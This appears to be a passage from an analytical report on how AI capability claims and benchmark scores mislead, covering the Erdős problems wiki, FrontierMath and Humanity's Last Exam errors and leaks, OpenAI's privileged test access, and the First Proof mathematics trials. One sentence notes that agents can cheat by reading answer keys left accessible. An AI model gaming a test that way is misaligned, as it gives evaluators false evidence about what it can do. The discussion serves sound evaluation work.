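A label with two values, open and solved, cannot show who solved a problem or when. After the October episode Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, started a public wiki page that records what AI contributed to each Erdős problem. It separates results by how much people contributed and by whether similar work already existed. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, counts the entries up to June 30, 2026:

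| Category | Problems | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 57 | No significant human part, no comparable earlier work known |
| AI alone, earlier work found afterward | 24 | No significant human part, but comparable work existed |
| AI building on earlier work | 37 | No significant human part, starting from known work |
| People and AI together | 116 | A significant human part |
| Literature search | 77 | AI helped look for earlier or related work |
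| Formalization | 184 | Translating a proof or result into a computer-checkable language |
| Rewriting | 9 | Help with presentation |
| Computation | 3 | Help with calculations |

Under this scheme the ten problems of October 2025 count as literature searches, and Weil's mistake would have been hard to make. The second row exists because of cases like problem 397, where a result looks new until someone finds an older one. An entry can move from the first row to the second long after a company has announced the result, which is a good reason to date any count taken from the page.

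The page mixes full solutions to Erdős problems with partial, incorrect and unverified ones, so the 57 is not the number of problems that AI has solved by itself. The categories also overlap, so adding up the rows would count some problems more than once. The page has no denominator, because hardly anyone reports the problems on which a model made no progress. *From Solvers to Research* therefore treats the counts as a description of the page and not as a success rate.

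Readers can use a single web page that records AI contributions to Erdős problems to check both exaggerated and dismissive claims. Scientific American drew on it in February 2026 to report that AI had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October. Most of this help was literature search, but in at least two cases a model had built an original proof with little human input. "AI has solved 100 Erdős problems" and "AI only finds old papers" were therefore both false that month. The page depended on volunteers, who have stopped updating it, and Quanta Magazine reports that Terence Tao has stepped away from the Erdős community to get other work done.

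### The launch of GPT-5

No one keeps a list for checking the claim that a model is "a legitimate Ph.D-level expert in anything". When Altman said this on stage in August 2025, people responded with jokes. Users asked ChatGPT to draw maps and shared screenshots in which American states had misspelled or invented names. Many people seemed to think these errors were enough to disprove the claim.

The screenshot is weak evidence, because lettering a generated picture is a different task from knowing the names of the states. Anyone who wanted to test GPT-5's geography could have asked for the names in text. A screenshot also doesn't show how often such errors occur. If only one answer in 100,000 were ridiculous, a service that gives 100 million answers a day would still produce 1,000 ridiculous ones daily. Altman's claim has the same defect, since it specifies no tasks, no number of attempts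 and no experts for comparison.

Almost anyone can see that a map is wrong, but very few people can tell whether an answer about protein chemistry is right, so failures on easy tasks spread further than successes on hard ones. Errors on hard tasks can go unnoticed for the same reason, as with the "bunk" laboratory protocols that worried Andrew White about o1. The examples people see can therefore make a model look worse or better than it is, depending on the task.

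People then interpreted the Erdős story in light of the "PhD-level" label. Landymore wrote that ten solved problems would have been an awesome demonstration of ChatGPT's supposed PhD-level intelligence, and treated the retraction as one more reason to doubt it. The retraction showed that Weil had misread a colleague's post. It also confirmed that GPT-5 was very good at finding papers, but it gave no other evidence for or against the model's ability.

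### Where exaggeration enters

The Erdős claim was already false when it came out of OpenAI. Research on health news suggests that hype about science usually starts at the source, though people often blame journalists for it. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the journal articles those releases described, and 668 related news stories.

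They took the journal article as the baseline and looked for three kinds of exaggeration: more direct advice to readers than the article gave, stronger causal claims from a correlation than the article made, and, for research on animals, cells or simulations, conclusions about people that the article had not drawn. For example, if an article reported that wine drinkers had more cancer, a press release saying that wine causes cancer would count as exaggerated. The team then compared the news stories that followed exaggerated press releases with those that followed accurate ones.

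| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it, after an exaggerated release | News stories that had it, after an accurate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The study expresses the difference as an odds ratio, which is about 20 for causal claims. The odds of exaggeration in the news were 81 to 19 after an exaggerated release and 18 to 82 after an accurate one. Combining these rates with the numbers of news stories suggests that roughly 70% of the stories that overstated a cause followed a press release that had already done so. In the remaining 30% or so, journalists working from an accurate release added the exaggeration themselves.

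These are correlations, so the study cannot prove that the press release caused the exaggeration in the news. A scientist who overstates a result to the press office may also overstate it to a reporter. This matters little for the question of who exaggerated first, because the scientist is the source either way. Sumner and colleagues point out that the journal articles used as the baseline can also contain exaggeration, so the true rates are probably higher.

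Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. The result for causal claims was almost identical, with 82% of news stories exaggerating after an exaggerated release and 16% after an accurate one. Conclusions about people showed a similar pattern, at 72% and 9%. The result for advice did not replicate, as news stories contained exaggerated advice slightly more often when the press release did not. Bratton and colleagues think the definition of exaggerated advice was at fault. A journalist who reports that chocolate may lower the risk of a disease, and sensibly adds that readers should not overindulge, would count as exaggerating if the journal article had no such advice.

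Exaggeration brought the universities little extra coverage. In the 2014 study, reporters covered 57% of the press releases with exaggerated causal claims and 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The replication found 57% and 56%. But in a Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues describe, exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to make the news. Caveats did not appear to reduce coverage. In the 2014 sample, 69% of the press releases that qualified a causal claim got coverage, compared with 51% of those that did not, though few releases had such caveats. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports that overstated causal claims in press releases became less common after the research.

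It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. Anyone can compare a university's press release with the peer-reviewed article it describes. An AI company often publishes the result, the announcement and the executive's post on the same day, before any outside reviewer has seen them. The finding about coverage may not apply either, because universities needed reporters to reach the public in 2011, while Bubeck's post reached 100,000 people without one.

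Studies of AI in the news have mostly examined tone rather than accuracy. *The guarded engagement loop*, a 2026 paper on why people hold back from using AI, cites a large study of headlines around the world. Most were neutral, and more were negative than positive. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* describes a shift "from concern to optimism" after the launch of ChatGPT. But tone is a poor guide to accuracy. A frightening story about AI replacing every lawyer may overstate what AI can do far more than a cheerful one about a chatbot that drafts letters.

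The examples in AI point to exaggeration in both places where health researchers found it. With o1, OpenAI's own post stated the limit, but headline writers left it out. With GPT-5, the chief executive made the overclaim, so reporters could mislead readers even by quoting it word for word.

### The robot lawyer

Regulators can act against companies that use deceptive claims to sell products. DoNotPay began in 2015 as a chatbot that helped people fight traffic tickets, and later expanded to other legal matters and advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, accused it of deceiving customers. Engadget's *DoNotPay 'robot lawyer' fined $193K by the FTC* covered the case, which was part of Operation AI Comply, a wider campaign against deceptive AI claims.

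The FTC's central allegation was that DoNotPay had never tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed at the level of a human lawyer when it wrote legal documents and gave advice. The FTC also said the company had not hired or retained any attorneys to judge the quality and accuracy of its legal features. The agency only had to argue that DoNotPay had promised a substitute for a lawyer's expertise without evidence that it was selling one, not that the chatbot had performed worse than a lawyer in a direct comparison.

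DoNotPay settled the FTC's allegations without admitting or denying them, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*, so the case did not establish how good or bad the chatbot was. The order, which the FTC finalized in early 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. The company may no longer claim that its service can replace a professional service unless it has, in the FTC's words, "evidence to back it up".

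This kind of correction is slow. Some of the customers due a warning had signed up three years before the complaint, while Bubeck's second post was up for about a day. But unlike a reply on X, the order is binding. It requires DoNotPay to have evidence before it makes the claim again, whereas Bloom could shame OpenAI's staff into deleting a false sentence but couldn't stop them from posting another.

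The requirement suits a product like DoNotPay's because the comparison is easy to set up. Testers could hire lawyers, give them and the chatbot the same cases, and have other lawyers grade the documents without knowing who wrote them. Altman's promise of an expert in "anything" is harder to test this way because OpenAI would first have to say which experts it meant, and at which tasks.

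## How errors, leaks and privileged access distort test scores

A benchmark score is a more precise claim than "an expert in anything", but it can still be wrong. Errors in the *answer key*, the set of answers a benchmark counts as correct, mostly make a model look weaker than it is. Leaked questions make it look stronger, and a developer's private access to the test can do the same. All three concerns came up with FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and Epoch AI has published enough detail to estimate how much each mattered.

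### How FrontierMath works

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, when older mathematics tests had become too easy to separate the best models. More than 60 mathematicians helped it produce new problems. At launch the leading models solved under 2% of them, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Terence Tao looked at some of the research-level problems, called them extremely difficult and thought AI might take several years to solve the hardest.

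The original 300 problems came in three tiers, from hard undergraduate and olympiad questions (Tier 1) to exploratory problems like those a student meets early in a doctorate (Tier 3). In July 2025 Epoch AI added 50 harder problems as Tier 4. Most of the people who wrote them were professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each spent weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into a single question. The best model at the time scored about 5% on Tier 4.

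Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* allows a model to reason at length and run short Python programs, using up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem. The model then submits a small program that returns its answer, often a whole number. The grading software compares this answer with the key and gives one point or none.

Nobody grades the reasoning, which keeps grading cheap and consistent but lets a model earn the point with a lucky assumption. When Tier 4 came out, AI models had solved three of its problems in total, and henry notes that those solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but poorly justified. Conversely, a model that reasons flawlessly gets no credit if the answer key is wrong.

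### Wrong answer keys

On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in its benchmark *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. OpenAI had found more errors than expected while testing its models, henry reports, and Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspect problems for mathematicians to check. A month later, Epoch AI released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

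| | Problems in the old version | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors | Perfect solver's score if every error spoiled the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 57% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 62% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 58% |

The last column follows from simple arithmetic. If a share *e* of the keys is wrong, a solver who gets every problem right will disagree with all the wrong keys and score only 1 − *e*. A solver who gets a share *a* of the problems right will score about

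s = a(1 − e), which gives a = s/(1 − e).

The formula assumes that wrong answer keys are equally common among easy and hard problems, and that a model never gives the same wrong answer as the key.

Before the audit, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. If every error had made the answer key wrong, these scores would correspond to solving 87% and 61% of the problems. The true figures were probably lower, because some errors, such as a slip in the wording, may leave the intended question clear enough for a model to answer. But a score of 50% is weak evidence of what a model cannot do when the true figure could be as high as 87%.

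Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists an October 2025 newsletter titled "Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models" and gives its finding that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. Many of the problems turned out to have errors, which probably explain part of the limit that Epoch AI attributed to the models.

Testers can detect errors in an answer key by looking for problems on which several good models give the same answer but the key has a different one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a case from January 2026 in which a public sample problem contained a misprint, and several models had been correctly answering the problem as printed. That same month, Epoch AI found a fault in its grading of a Tier 4 problem and had to give credit to GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2. Each of the 48 problems in the private set is worth about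 two percentage points.

Because this method starts from models' objections, it tends to raise scores more than it should. If a model makes the same mistake as the problem's author, nobody notices and the model keeps credit for a wrong answer. Review by mathematicians prevents bad corrections, but it doesn't catch errors that nobody flags.

Faults outside the answer key can also lower a score. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, network errors and timeouts affected 8 of the 48 problems, and the model got no credit for most of these. Its published score was 2%.

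### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam included a question only if leading AI models failed it. This rule favored questions with wrong answer keys, because models are almost always marked wrong on them.

The effect can be large even if contributors are careful. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 submissions, or 3,500, had a wrong answer in the key, and that the models were marked wrong on all of them. Those 3,500 would make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that passed the filter. Human reviewers could still catch the errors afterward, but they spent only a few minutes on each question, as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* points out.

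The laboratory FutureHouse used its own literature-searching AI and independent experts to audit the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The exam's makers then checked a health-focused group of questions and found that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must object before an answer counts as wrong.

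In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. They judged 668 sound as written, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Questions outside the 668 may still have had a correct answer key, because ten of the 19 kinds of defect on the team's list concern the worked solution, which is not used in scoring, and "uncertain" often means that the team lacked the expertise to decide.

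The corrections raised eight leading models' scores by 7 to 10 points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. If scores on the other questions hardly moved, roughly a quarter of the questions had such an error, which is close to what FutureHouse found in two subjects. Alibaba develops AI models, and its team used models' answers as part of its evidence, so the corrections may have the same upward bias as any audit that relies on models.

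With a quarter of the answer keys wrong, a perfect solver would score 75%. Claude Mythos Preview's score of 64.7% with tools would then be much closer to the maximum than it looks. The makers call this limit the "noise ceiling", and Phan and colleagues now maintain HLE-Rolling, a version they update as people report errors. They have also released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, half of these questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, and the firm uses them in its index instead of the original exam.

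Scores on the new versions are not comparable with scores on the older ones. In HLE-Rolling, for instance, the makers corrected the answer key, which raises scores, but also replaced some easy questions with harder ones, which lowers them.

### Leaked questions

A short formula shows how much contamination raises a score. Suppose that a model can solve a share *a* of the questions by itself and has memorized the answers to a share *c*, spread evenly over the test. Its score will be

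s = c + (1 − c)a,

which is c(1 − a) higher than it should be. A model that can solve 40% of the questions and has memorized 20% of the answers will score 52%. With the same leak, a model that can solve 95% will score 96%. A leak flatters a weak model far more than a strong one, and it becomes nearly impossible to detect once scores approach 100%.

Testers usually check for a leak by writing new questions of the same kind after the model has finished training. The model can't have memorized their answers, so it will score *a* on them, and any drop from its score on the old questions is an estimate of the leak. The estimate is reliable only if the new questions are about as hard as the old ones. Testers can also alter old questions, for example by changing a number so that the answer changes too. This lowers a model's score only if it was reciting the old answers.

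FrontierMath offers a check of a similar kind, because Epoch AI withheld some of the solutions from OpenAI. Epoch AI compared how GPT-5.4 Pro did on the two groups of problems in early 2026:

| | Problems whose solutions OpenAI had | Problems whose solutions Epoch AI held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Neither difference is statistically significant. The gap on Tiers 1–3 is in the direction a leak would produce, but its margin of error is about 15 points because only 53 problems were held out. If a leak caused the whole gap, the model would have memorized about 17% of the solutions OpenAI had. On Tier 4 the model did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar earlier result, in which GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems in two runs, five of them among the 20 held out. These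 results are good evidence against a large leak, but a leak of a few points would not show up in samples this small.

A leak can be hard to distinguish from good research. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently after finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. Epoch AI allows models to look up papers, and a mathematician would be pleased to find such a shortcut, but the answer is weaker evidence that the model could have done the work itself.

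Phan and colleagues took a stricter view for Humanity's Last Exam. They looked for questions that a model got right with web search but wrong without it, inspected each by hand, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. They also keep a private set of questions to measure how far models have adapted to the public ones, but their results page doesn't list scores for it.

Agents, which are models that use software to carry out tasks, can also cheat, for example by reading the answers if the test's software leaves them accessible.

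### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Epoch AI kept the FrontierMath problems secret from the public, but not from OpenAI. In January 2025, after complaints from contributors and researchers, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained the arrangement. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 core problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was still selecting. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

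Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. It asked before the launch in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. The agreement did allow Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was paying for the work. Epoch AI admitted that it should have done so more systematically, and that even after naming OpenAI it had not disclosed who owned the problems or had access to them.

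The crudest misuse of such access would be to train a model on the solutions. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to do this. But a company can gain an advantage without training on the test. If it tries several versions of a model, or several ways of prompting it, and keeps whichever does best on FrontierMath, some of that lead will be due to luck and will not carry over to new problems. The company can also use the test to decide what kinds of other problems to train on. Other developers could do neither, because OpenAI's access was exclusive.

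One clear benefit of access was that OpenAI's testing helped reveal the errors in the answer key, which a company would have had trouble finding from its final scores alone.

Epoch AI says it has improved its disclosure since then. It reports that, by the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, along with 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. It has also disclosed that xAI paid it to evaluate Grok 4, with no confidentiality agreement and no say over what Epoch AI published.

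### Two scores for o3

The secrecy made people suspicious of o3's score on FrontierMath. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, when the previous best was 2%. Epoch AI tested o3 after its release in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%. A smaller model, o3-mini, scored 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch AI's.

Epoch AI suggested three innocent explanations. OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or allowed more computing, or the difference might have come from the problems, since OpenAI used an early set of 180 and Epoch AI used a later set of 290.

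The change of problems cannot by itself explain the gap between o3's scores. A quarter of the 180 problems in the earlier set is 45. If the later set still contained nearly all of the earlier one, a model that solved those 45 and none of the new problems would have scored about 15% on it, not 10%.

More computing better explains why OpenAI's higher scores exceeded Epoch AI's. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, pointed out that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini each gave two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch AI's results are close to the lower scores. Glazer had also read the reasoning behind o3-mini's higher score and found that it was extremely long and that the model caught many of its own errors. Epoch AI's tests had a much tighter token limit, which it raised tenfold in November 2025 because newer models kept running out.

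OpenAI may also have tested a stronger internal version of o3 than the one it released. If so, the 25% score was accurate for a system that customers couldn't use, and readers who took it to describe the o3 they would get were misled.

The gap is poor evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the solutions. A model that had memorized them would have needed little computation to reproduce them, and the released version would probably have reproduced many of them too. The comparison is less informative about whether OpenAI used the problems to choose its best version or settings. No held-out set existed in December 2024, so nobody outside the company could check.

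### FrontierMath in late 2026

Scores on the corrected Tier 4 rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 90.2% and GPT-6 Astra 97.6%, which OpenAI rounds to 98%. The rise since GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% comes from both corrected answer keys and better models, so it doesn't measure model improvement alone.

In September 2026, henry reports, GPT-6 Astra also solved the only Tier 4 problem that no model had yet solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. This means that some model had solved each problem in at least one attempt, not that any one model had solved them all in a single run. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was fairly close to Pantone's own.

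Privileged access can hardly explain these results. Astra's score of 97.6% means it solved 40 of the 41 Tier 4 problems that are not public. Epoch AI had held out 20 problems and removed seven from the tier. If it did not change the arrangement, at least 13 of the held-out problems were still in the test, and Astra solved at least 12 of them. Claude Fable 5's score corresponds to 37 problems, three fewer than Astra's, and its developer, Anthropic, never had the access that OpenAI had.

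FrontierMath's Tier 4 can therefore no longer rank the best models, and Epoch AI has turned to unsolved problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) includes 68 from Erdős's list. Unsolved problems have no answer key that could contain errors or stored solutions that could leak.

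## Testing AI on unpublished research problems

First Proof requires the whole argument, whereas FrontierMath's grading software checks only a final answer. A group of mathematicians started the project in early 2026 to inform their colleagues and the public about what AI can do in mathematical research. By October it had run three rounds, or "batches", of ten problems each. The problems are all unpublished and came up in their authors' own research.

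In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao writes the usual claim about AI and research as a template: some AI tools will do some research tasks, at some expense, with some supervision, some success rate and some level of quality. The claim means little until somebody fills in the blanks. First Proof fills in most of them, though its first batch left several blank.

### The first batch

Daniel Spielman of Yale University, one of the founders, had noticed that people at AI companies wrote almost all the papers about using language models in mathematics. "It comes across as a bit of an advertisement," he said (Howlett, 2026, *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*).

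*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes ten questions that Spielman and ten others posted on February 5, 2026. The questions were lemmas, small theorems that a mathematician proves on the way to a larger one and seldom publishes separately, and each had a proof of at most five pages. The team uploaded the proofs in encrypted form, to be unlocked just before midnight on February 13. Nobody could look up the answers before then, and afterward anyone could confirm that the team had had them from the start.

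The team also tried the problems on the best public models, which produced a confident proof for every one. Only the proofs for Problems 9 and 10 were correct, according to Howlett (2026), in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Even that score overstates the models' success a little, because a nearly identical proof for Problem 9 already existed. An archived copy of the website of Problem 1's author contained a sketch of the proof, but the models still failed to fill in the gaps.

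OpenAI tried all ten problems with an unreleased model. On February 14, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that six of the proofs had "a high chance of being correct". Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lowered the number to five because the company now believed its proof for Problem 2 was wrong.

These five are hard to compare with the two that public models had solved. OpenAI was still training its model that week. James R. Lee, a researcher at the company, says the model solved Problems 9 and 10 early, then Problem 6, and two days later Problem 4. The five proofs therefore came from several versions of the model, and perhaps no single version could have produced them all. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising, and asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts commented. For some problems, they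 chose the best of a few attempts.

Choosing the best attempt can make a large difference. Suppose that a model proves a given lemma in one attempt out of three. Over three independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is

1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 70%.

Identifying the correct proof is mathematical work, and a person who can do it raises the success rate from 33% to 70%.

First Proof's rules prohibited mathematical help from people, and Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* calls OpenAI's human input "strictly against the rules". OpenAI disclosed the input, admitted that its process was "not as clean as we would like", and published all ten attempts, so readers could at least compare its successes with the total. The entry is still evidence that the unreleased model was ahead of the public ones, because the public models had failed on three of the five problems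 and a hint to retry a strategy provides much less than a proof.

Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* reports that the entrants' AI systems collectively solved at least six of the ten problems. But the organizers had no formal grading, found some solutions nearly impossible to check, and often could not tell how much a person had contributed. They registered a nonprofit foundation and designed the next batch to remove these doubts.

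### How the second batch worked

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that took from March to June. The team asked mathematicians in many fields for solved, unpublished problems that needed a nonstandard insight and had a proof of at most eight pages. Contributors agreed not to work for AI companies from March to September, and not to show their problems to any AI system unless an arrangement prevented the provider from keeping the data. They also wrote down in advance what was new about their solution and how hard they thought the problem was. Another expert checked each human proof.

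In late April the authors tested their problems on several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT 5.5 at high reasoning effort, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organizers wanted to exclude problems that a standard method or a nearby published proof would settle. The screening removed only two problems, which limits any bias against AI from leaving out what weaker models can solve. If both had stayed in and the best system had solved them, its score would have risen from 6 of 10 to 8 of 12, or from 60% to 67%. The request for problems that require a nonstandard insight probably matters more, because many of the lemmas mathematicians need day to day don't.

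The screening put Princeton University's system, Momus, at a greater disadvantage than the other entrants. Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had already failed all ten problems once, much as o1 had already failed most of Humanity's Last Exam. The other three systems relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was not used in the screening, although weaker related models were.

First Proof ran the tests itself between May 28 and June 1. Each system received the ten problems on a rented server and had 24 hours to return a written proof for each, with no human involvement. The organizers later published the problems, the solutions, the referees' reports, the logs and the code.

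They accepted only models that any member of the public could use, and harnesses built on such models. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, notes that this excluded Google's Aletheia, a system designed for mathematics, and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Kevin Barreto, who had withdrawn a claim about Erdős problem 333 the previous Christmas, would have liked the companies' internal models to be tested, to find out "where the actual frontier currently is". The June scores are a good guide to what a mathematician could have bought on May 28, but his objection is fair if they are supposed to show the best that AI could do. OpenAI's internal model had beaten the public ones in February, and in May the company had announced the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Lauren Williams of Harvard University, one of the organizers,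 argued that a public service should test what the public can get.

Thirty experts, three for each problem, met at Harvard on June 4 and 5 to grade the solutions. They knew the systems only by random animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. Two or three referees read each solution and put it in one of four categories:

- essentially flawless
- minor revisions, for errors that are easy to correct
- major revisions, for a sound strategy with a serious flaw in its execution
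- reject, for a strategy that cannot clearly be saved

The first two counted as a pass. To separate minor from major revisions, referees asked themselves whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to make the repair without anyone checking it. They had to give a comprehensible, correct proof at least "minor revisions", even if it was badly written or referenced. The editors then settled on one verdict for each solution.

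First Proof got part of its money from the companies it tested. It asked for donations from firms whose systems it was considering, and Anthropic and OpenAI gave without conditions. The donations helped pay for creating the problems and assessing the solutions. Referees received modest research funding from them, but editors and directors did not. A foundation that hopes for further donations has some reason not to offend donors. But the referees did not know whose work they were reading, and outsiders can check their verdicts against the published proofs. First Proof also kept control of its problems and ran every test, whereas OpenAI had owned the core FrontierMath problems.

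### Results and costs in June

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus University) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with a single prompt | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | $1,014 |

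Momus's result is weak evidence about Gemini, partly because of the screening. Momus's developers also found signs that a software fault in at least four calls to the model had corrupted the runs.

The verdicts on ProofCouncil's solutions add up to a score of six, though some news reports gave it as "six or seven". Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, attributes the uncertainty to answers on the borderline between passing and failing, but the referees agreed on whether each of ProofCouncil's solutions passed. A better explanation is Problem 6, for which ProofCouncil submitted nothing because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors until the harness ran out of time.

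ProofCouncil solved six problems under the conditions of the test, but seven is a reasonable estimate of what it could do when the servers worked. Abouzaid and colleagues think that ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved Problem 6 as well. It relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which solved that problem by itself, and it did at least as well as that model on all the others. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof of Problem 6 came from a separate retry, which strengthens the case for seven. First Proof later used seven as the basis for comparison. By coincidence, seven is also the number of problems that at least one of the four systems solved.

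A harness did not always improve on the model inside it. The UCLA system and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed the same five problems, though the UCLA run cost 41 times as much. ProofCouncil did better. In its central loop, described in *ProofCouncil* (2026), one model acts as author and another as critic. The author model revises a proof in response to the critic's findings, can run calculations and search the web, and keeps notes on failed ideas so that a later round can continue the work.

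ProofCouncil spent $215 on the four problems that it and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro both solved. It spent about $2,970 on the other five and solved two of them, so each additional solution cost roughly $1,500 on average. Problem 4 was the most expensive, at $951, and ProofCouncil failed to solve it.

One of the two extra passes was on Problem 5, which asks whether a certain equation with random noise can settle into more than one long-run pattern of behavior. Three human authors had needed four to five weeks and a mix of expertise to show that it cannot. ProofCouncil proved this by a new method and got a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated its proof essentially flawless.

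Problem 3 was more open-ended. It concerns a set of weights that add up to 1. For each weight, a coin is tossed that lands heads with probability *p*, and the weights whose coins land heads are added up. Their total is *p* on average. For which values of *p* is the total at least *p* with probability at least *p*, whatever the weights? The human authors had proved this inequality only for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶, by linking the question to a famous conjecture, and they suspect that it holds up to 1/3. ProofCouncil did not find that link. It showed that the inequality can fail for every *p* between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2, and proved it for *p* = 1/*k* and, apparently for the first time, for *p* = 2/*k* with *k* at least 6. The referees judged these results correct and new, but nobody has a complete answer to the question.

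Critics could also object that a problem with a proof of at most eight pages is too small to represent research. Short proofs can take a long time to find, though, as the authors' own accounts show:

| Problem | Human effort, as the authors describe it | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7, combinatorial topology | A few hours | All four |
| 1, computability theory | Several days | Three |
| 4, metric geometry | Two weeks, at a third of working time | None |
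| 10, von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | None |
| 5, stochastic equations | Four to five weeks | One |
| 6, lattice theory | Four to five months | Two of the three that submitted |

These are rough recollections and estimates, and First Proof did not give the ten problems to a group of people for comparison. Still, the time people took on a problem was a poor predictor of whether the systems could solve it. Two of the four systems solved a problem that had taken a pair of mathematicians several months, but all four failed on one that had taken Larry Guth of MIT the equivalent of a few full working days.

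Williams suggests that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature, in subject or method. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team saw two patterns in the failures. Sometimes the systems lacked one last unexpected idea, and sometimes they had the right plan but could not work out all the details. The eight-page limit excludes projects that require a mathematician to build a theory over many papers, so the scores don't measure how well AI does on those.

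### Copied proofs and invented theorems

Two problems show how much a pass or a failure can leave out. Richard Schwartz of Brown University wrote Problem 2 as a variant of a theorem he had published in 2025. The theorem concerns Möbius bands, which are strips joined into a loop with a half twist. It states that a Möbius band made of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. In the new problem, the band consists of triangles, and the map that places it in space shortens each triangle's side along the band's edge and lengthens its other two sides. The published theorem does not apply because paper does not stretch or shrink. A solver must either find a new proof or recognize that the old proof is relevant and adapt it.

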